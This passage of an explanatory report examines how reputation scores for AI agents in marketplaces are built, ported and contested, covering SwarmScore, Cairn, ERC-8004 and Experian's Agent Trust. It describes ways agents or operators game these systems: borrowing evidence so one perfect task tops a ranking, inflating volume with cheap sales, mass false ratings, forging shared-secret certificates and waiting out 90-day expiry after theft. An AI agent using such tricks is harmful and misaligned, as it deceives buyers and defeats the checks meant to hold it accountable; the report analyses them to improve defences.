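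A platform's score may also measure something that an outside buyer doesn't care about. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* used a language model to grade three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters on Moltbook, the social network for agents. The grades were almost unrelated to karma, the platform's popularity points (a correlation of 0.02). A second model largely agreed with the first, so the grades weren't random. Both models graded comments rather than paid work, but a market that imported karma as a sign of reliability would probably learn very little from it.

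### Separate scores for separate kinds of work

AgentReputation, proposed by Chishti and colleagues, judges an agent only on its "reputation card" for the kind of work a buyer needs. If an agent's card for security audits shows little past work, the system could refuse the agent or require a larger deposit, and the agent could build up the card through less important audits.

Ignoring other kinds of work protects buyers from irrelevant praise but discards some useful evidence. If none of the hospital's candidates has translated a patient leaflet, it would be sensible to prefer one that has translated 300 manuals well over one with no record.

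In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) measured how much it helps to score agents separately for each app. They used published results for 14 agents, each of which had attempted the same 168 tasks in seven apps. Always using the agent with the best overall record would have completed 48.8 per cent of the tasks, while using the best agent for each app would have completed 54.2 per cent. The gain was small partly because agents that did well in one app usually did well in the others, with an average correlation of 0.79.

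Even that gain may be partly luck, because Xia and Wang chose the best agent for each app and measured its success on the same tasks. With 14 agents and about 24 tasks per app, one agent will often come out ahead by chance. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.06 to 0.09 in subsets with 9 to 12 tasks per app, by 0.04 with 24 tasks, and by only 0.01 in a harder set with about 48 tasks per app. Xia and Wang attribute this pattern to differences in how closely the skills were related, but chance would produce a similar pattern. They expect separate scores to be more useful in markets with more specialised agents, which seems reasonable.

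### How far to discount an imported score

The hospital could count the old record in part. A simple prediction of agent 731's success rate at the hospital is

prediction = local average + r × (imported score − average where the agent earned it)

Here r is the correlation between sellers' success rates in the two markets. Suppose agent 731 scored 98 per cent in the first market, and the average seller scores 80 per cent in both. If the work is very different and r is 0.3, the agent's predicted score in the second market is 80 + 0.3 × 18, or about 85 per cent. If the work is similar and r is 0.9, it is about 96 per cent.

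The formula assumes that sellers' scores are equally spread out in the two markets. If the hospital's sellers differed from one another only half as much, the adjustment should be half as large. The average in the old market matters too, because a score of 98 is less impressive where most sellers get 95.

| Average in the old market | Prediction if r = 0.3 | Prediction if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.4% | 96.2% |
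| 95% | 80.9% | 82.7% |

An imported score should therefore come with the average for its market, which a certificate about a single agent usually leaves out.

Estimating r requires results from sellers that have worked in both places. A new market will have few such sellers, so any estimate there will be a guess. Zhang and colleagues automate the estimate in their design for agent networks, where reputation in one topic counts for less in another if past results in the two have been weakly related.

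A bad guess at r does less harm once local results arrive. Suppose the hospital gives the prediction the same weight as ten local jobs, and agent 731 then does 12 of its first 20 leaflets well. The updated estimate is 72 per cent if the hospital assumed an r of 0.9, and 68 per cent if it assumed 0.3.

Borrowing evidence in a careless way can be worse than ignoring it. Xia and Wang tested a rule that averaged an agent's results across related apps, with results from other apps counting one-tenth as much. If an agent has done n note-taking tasks perfectly and no phone tasks, its phone score under this rule is

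(0.1 × n × 100%) ÷ (0.1 × n) = 100%

If an agent's average contains only evidence borrowed from other kinds of task, the discount on that evidence cancels out. One perfect note-taking task was enough to put an agent with no ability at phone tasks at the top of the phone list. Refusing to borrow evidence for agents that had never tried a phone task stopped this attack, though Xia and Wang say that an attacker can get past the rule with some effort.

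Starting from the local average is safer, since a perfect imported score predicts only 86 per cent when r is 0.3. However, r describes ordinary sellers, and a cheat that does easy work honestly to win harder jobs won't follow the same pattern.

### One score for everyone

Stone (2026), in *SwarmScore V1*, proposes a score from 0 to 1,000 that would follow an agent between markets. Stone's company, SwarmSync.AI, would issue it as a signed certificate. The formula uses the last 90 days:

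score = 400 × c × min(1, C/100) + 600 × p × min(1, P/50)

C is the number of web-browsing tasks checked by a tool called Conduit, and c is the share that succeeded. P is the number of sales paid through escrow, and p is the share that settled successfully. In Stone's example, an agent succeeds in 76 of 80 browsing tasks and 38 of 40 sales, which gives 304 + 456 = 760.

The formula is public, so anyone can check it, but it has a serious flaw. Until an agent reaches 100 tasks and 50 sales, multiplying its success rate by its volume just gives its number of successes, so failures don't affect the result. An agent with 76 successes in 100 tasks and 38 in 50 sales also scores 760, even though it has failed 36 times and the agent in the example failed only six times.

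The score also favours SwarmSync's customers, because Conduit is a SwarmSync product. If agent 731 doesn't use Conduit, 50 perfect sales earn it only 600 points. That leaves the agent in the bottom tier (below 700), which Stone describes as "Unproven, unreliable, or new".

A high score lets a seller receive more of its money in advance. At 1,000 points, only 25 per cent of the payment stays in escrow, so a seller could collect $15,000 of a $20,000 order before delivering anything. The formula doesn't account for the size of past sales, so 50 sales at $2 count as much as 50 at $2,000. Stone's list of known attacks includes inflating volume with cheap sales.

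The certificate isn't fully portable either. Its signature uses a shared secret, so any market that can check a certificate can also forge one. A public-key signature would fix this.

SecureAuth (2026) runs a free public registry that rates AI agents used in businesses. It makes the assessments itself and calls the registry vendor-neutral, but it also sells a platform that supplies the kinds of controls it recommends for each agent. Its ratings may be accurate, but it can sell more if agents look risky.

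### Records that each reader scores

The alternative is to share the records and let each buyer or scoring service calculate its own score, as the ERC-8004 registries already do. The hospital could then count only medical translations, and the furniture maker only manuals.

theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau* suggests a compromise with five separate grades, for who the agent is, whose authority it has, how it has behaved, who controls its systems and who answers for failures. It adds that nobody should both supply the evidence for a grade and decide the grade. SwarmSync would break this rule because it supplies Conduit's results and calculates the score. The author also has an interest in the proposal, since the article promotes Agentcy Labs, which wants to supply some of the missing pieces.

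Shared records with several competing scores seem the better choice. They would expose mistakes like the one in SwarmScore's formula, but they require companies to share much more information.

### Why a company would report honestly to its rivals

Writing a review takes time, and the furniture maker gains little by warning competitors about a terrible translator. Praising an excellent one may fill the translator's schedule and raise its prices.

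*Reputation as Community Memory* says that earlier reputation systems for web services never got beyond prototypes because too few people left ratings. Cairn, the system it describes, can monitor each outside tool that a coding agent uses and have a small language model rate the result automatically. This removes most of the work of leaving ratings and solves the shortage for faults that appear immediately. It doesn't help with bad Polish that nobody notices for ten months, or give a company a reason to leave the program switched on.

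A market could let only contributors read the shared records. Some companies would then submit worthless praise to gain access, so the market would need to check reviews against later results and give careless reviewers less weight.

Fear of retaliation also keeps customers from reporting problems, especially where companies both buy from and sell to one another. A registry could withhold both sides' reviews until each had submitted one or a deadline had passed. That would stop a seller from answering a bad review with another, but not from refusing the customer's next order. Hiding reviewers' names would protect them more, but readers would then need an intermediary to confirm that ten complaints came from ten different customers.

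False complaints are more dangerous when few satisfied customers leave ratings. In simulations of Cairn, agents that gave every other agent the lowest rating did almost no harm while they were a minority, but as their number approached that of the honest raters, the system wrongly condemned nearly every honest agent. Only those who leave ratings count, so a small group of slanderers could succeed if most satisfied customers left none.

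Buyers can also miss complaints that are in the system. When the researchers searched Cairn by describing a task, the tool or data source that an agent had used for that task appeared in the top five results 65 per cent of the time. Tools and data sources with mostly bad reviews appeared 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the others, because descriptions of failures resembled the search less closely. A search that turns up no warnings therefore doesn't show that a seller is safe.

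### Customers' secrets

A receipt can reveal that a furniture company is about to enter Poland, or which hospital is translating leaflets for an unannounced drug trial. Hashing the documents hides their text, but a competitor may still be able to infer such plans from the names, dates and prices.

Reid and colleagues recommend selective disclosure, which lets an agent prove a claim without revealing the details behind it. For instance, it can prove that it has enough money without showing its balance. Similarly, agent 731 could prove that 290 of its 300 jobs passed review without naming the customers.

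SwarmScore certificates also show only 90-day totals, not individual transactions, so the hospital can't tell whether the jobs involved medical texts, how large they were, or whether one friend ordered them all. These details would show whether the record is relevant, but customers often want to keep them private. A reasonable compromise is to publish the type of work, a price range and the number of separate customers, and to have an auditor check the underlying receipts.

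Chishti and colleagues list this conflict as an unsolved problem. Adding random noise to the data, for example, protects privacy but weakens the evidence. Companies may also be unable to show outsiders the private software an agent worked on.

Wu and Konstantinidis note that the European Union's privacy law gives people rights to correct and delete their personal data. A self-employed translator named in a permanent public record might be unable to use those rights.

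### Contesting a false entry

An agent's owner can reply to a false rating on ERC-8004, but nobody decides who is right. SwarmScore's draft refers readers to section 11.3 for its appeals process, but that section doesn't exist.

*Distance from the Truth* (2026), a paper on how payment firms vet merchants, describes a fairer procedure. The firm keeps the original entry and adds the corrected evidence, the reason for the correction and the new decision. A named reviewer is responsible, unresolved cases have a target date, and the firm limits its use of any credibly disputed entry. The paper also warns against treating missing evidence as fraud. Following this advice would help honest newcomers with short records. For valuable contracts between agents, Reid and colleagues suggest naming an arbitrator and agreeing on standards of evidence in advance.

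Credit bureaus show that a right to complain isn't enough. US law requires them to investigate disputes reasonably, but the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) says they use a poor automated process and that 5 million people filed complaints about them in 2025. It cites a government study in which one in five consumers had a verified error in their credit report.

ProPublica describes a Colorado accountant whose credit score fell by about 85 points because of a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. The loan's account manager confirmed that she didn't owe it, but the credit bureaus hadn't removed it after nearly a year.

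The law also requires a bureau to delete an entry it can't verify. According to NCLC's *What States Can Do Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026), courts have weakened this rule by making consumers prove that a debt isn't theirs.

Agent registries could adopt the rule unchanged, but few of today's ratings would survive a challenge, because almost none cite a payment or task. Sellers could then remove honest complaints by disputing all of them. A better rule would briefly suspend a disputed rating and restore it if the reviewer produces a signed receipt. The receipt would prove that the reviewer was a customer, and an arbitrator could decide whether the complaint was fair.

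### When old failures should expire

Cairn halves the weight of a rating every three days, so a month-old rating has about a thousandth of its original weight. That suits a web service whose speed changes from day to day. It would be useless for furniture manuals, since the first complaint might arrive long after the good ratings had faded.

SwarmScore deletes all records after 90 days, so an agent that steals $20,000 can wait three months and have the same empty record as a newcomer, without changing its name.

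*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites economic research suggesting that erasing some records can stop buyers from concentrating on a few agents with long, favourable histories. If every buyer picks the seller with 3,000 good jobs, a better newcomer may never get a chance. Records of old successes may therefore need to expire, as well as records of old failures.

Registries should keep different events on record for different lengths of time. Slow responses might fade within days. Bad translations might fade within a few years, counted from when the customer could reasonably have noticed them. Proven theft should stay on the operator's record much longer, even after the operator replaces the agent's software.

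### The power of a dominant score

The credit bureau Experian is building a scoring system for AI agents. Agent Trust, announced in April 2026, would link shopping agents to verified consumers and maintain a registry that scores agents on their behaviour (Experian, 2026). Cloudflare, which says it protects about 20 per cent of internet traffic, would enforce the checks before an agent's request reached a shop. According to The Paypers, Experian presents the system as an extension of its existing verification services. The security company DataDome joined in October to monitor how agents behave (Rijo, 2026).

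theCUBE Research objects that owners can't inspect Experian's scoring method or appeal against a score, although a low score could keep their agents out of many shops at once. Its author wants registries to publish their methods and keep a public log of every downgrade. Riley also argues for open, accountable institutions, and his organisation runs one that he thinks could serve as a model.

A single cut-off score can also prevent buyers from getting new evidence about low-scoring agents. In one simulation, Cairn had to identify agents that always gave wrong answers. On a scale where 1 means catching every bad agent and accusing no others, it scored 1.00 when buyers chose sellers at random, but 0.07 when they used only agents above a fixed score. With the cut-off, nobody hired the low-scoring agents, so no new evidence arrived and the old evidence faded. An honest agent with a mistakenly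 low score would also get no jobs, so it couldn't correct the mistake.

Buyers can reduce both dangers by using different scoring services and occasionally giving a low-rated agent a small job. If the hospital and the furniture maker use separate services and one service makes an error, agent 731 loses some of its customers, but the others can still hire it and report how it did.
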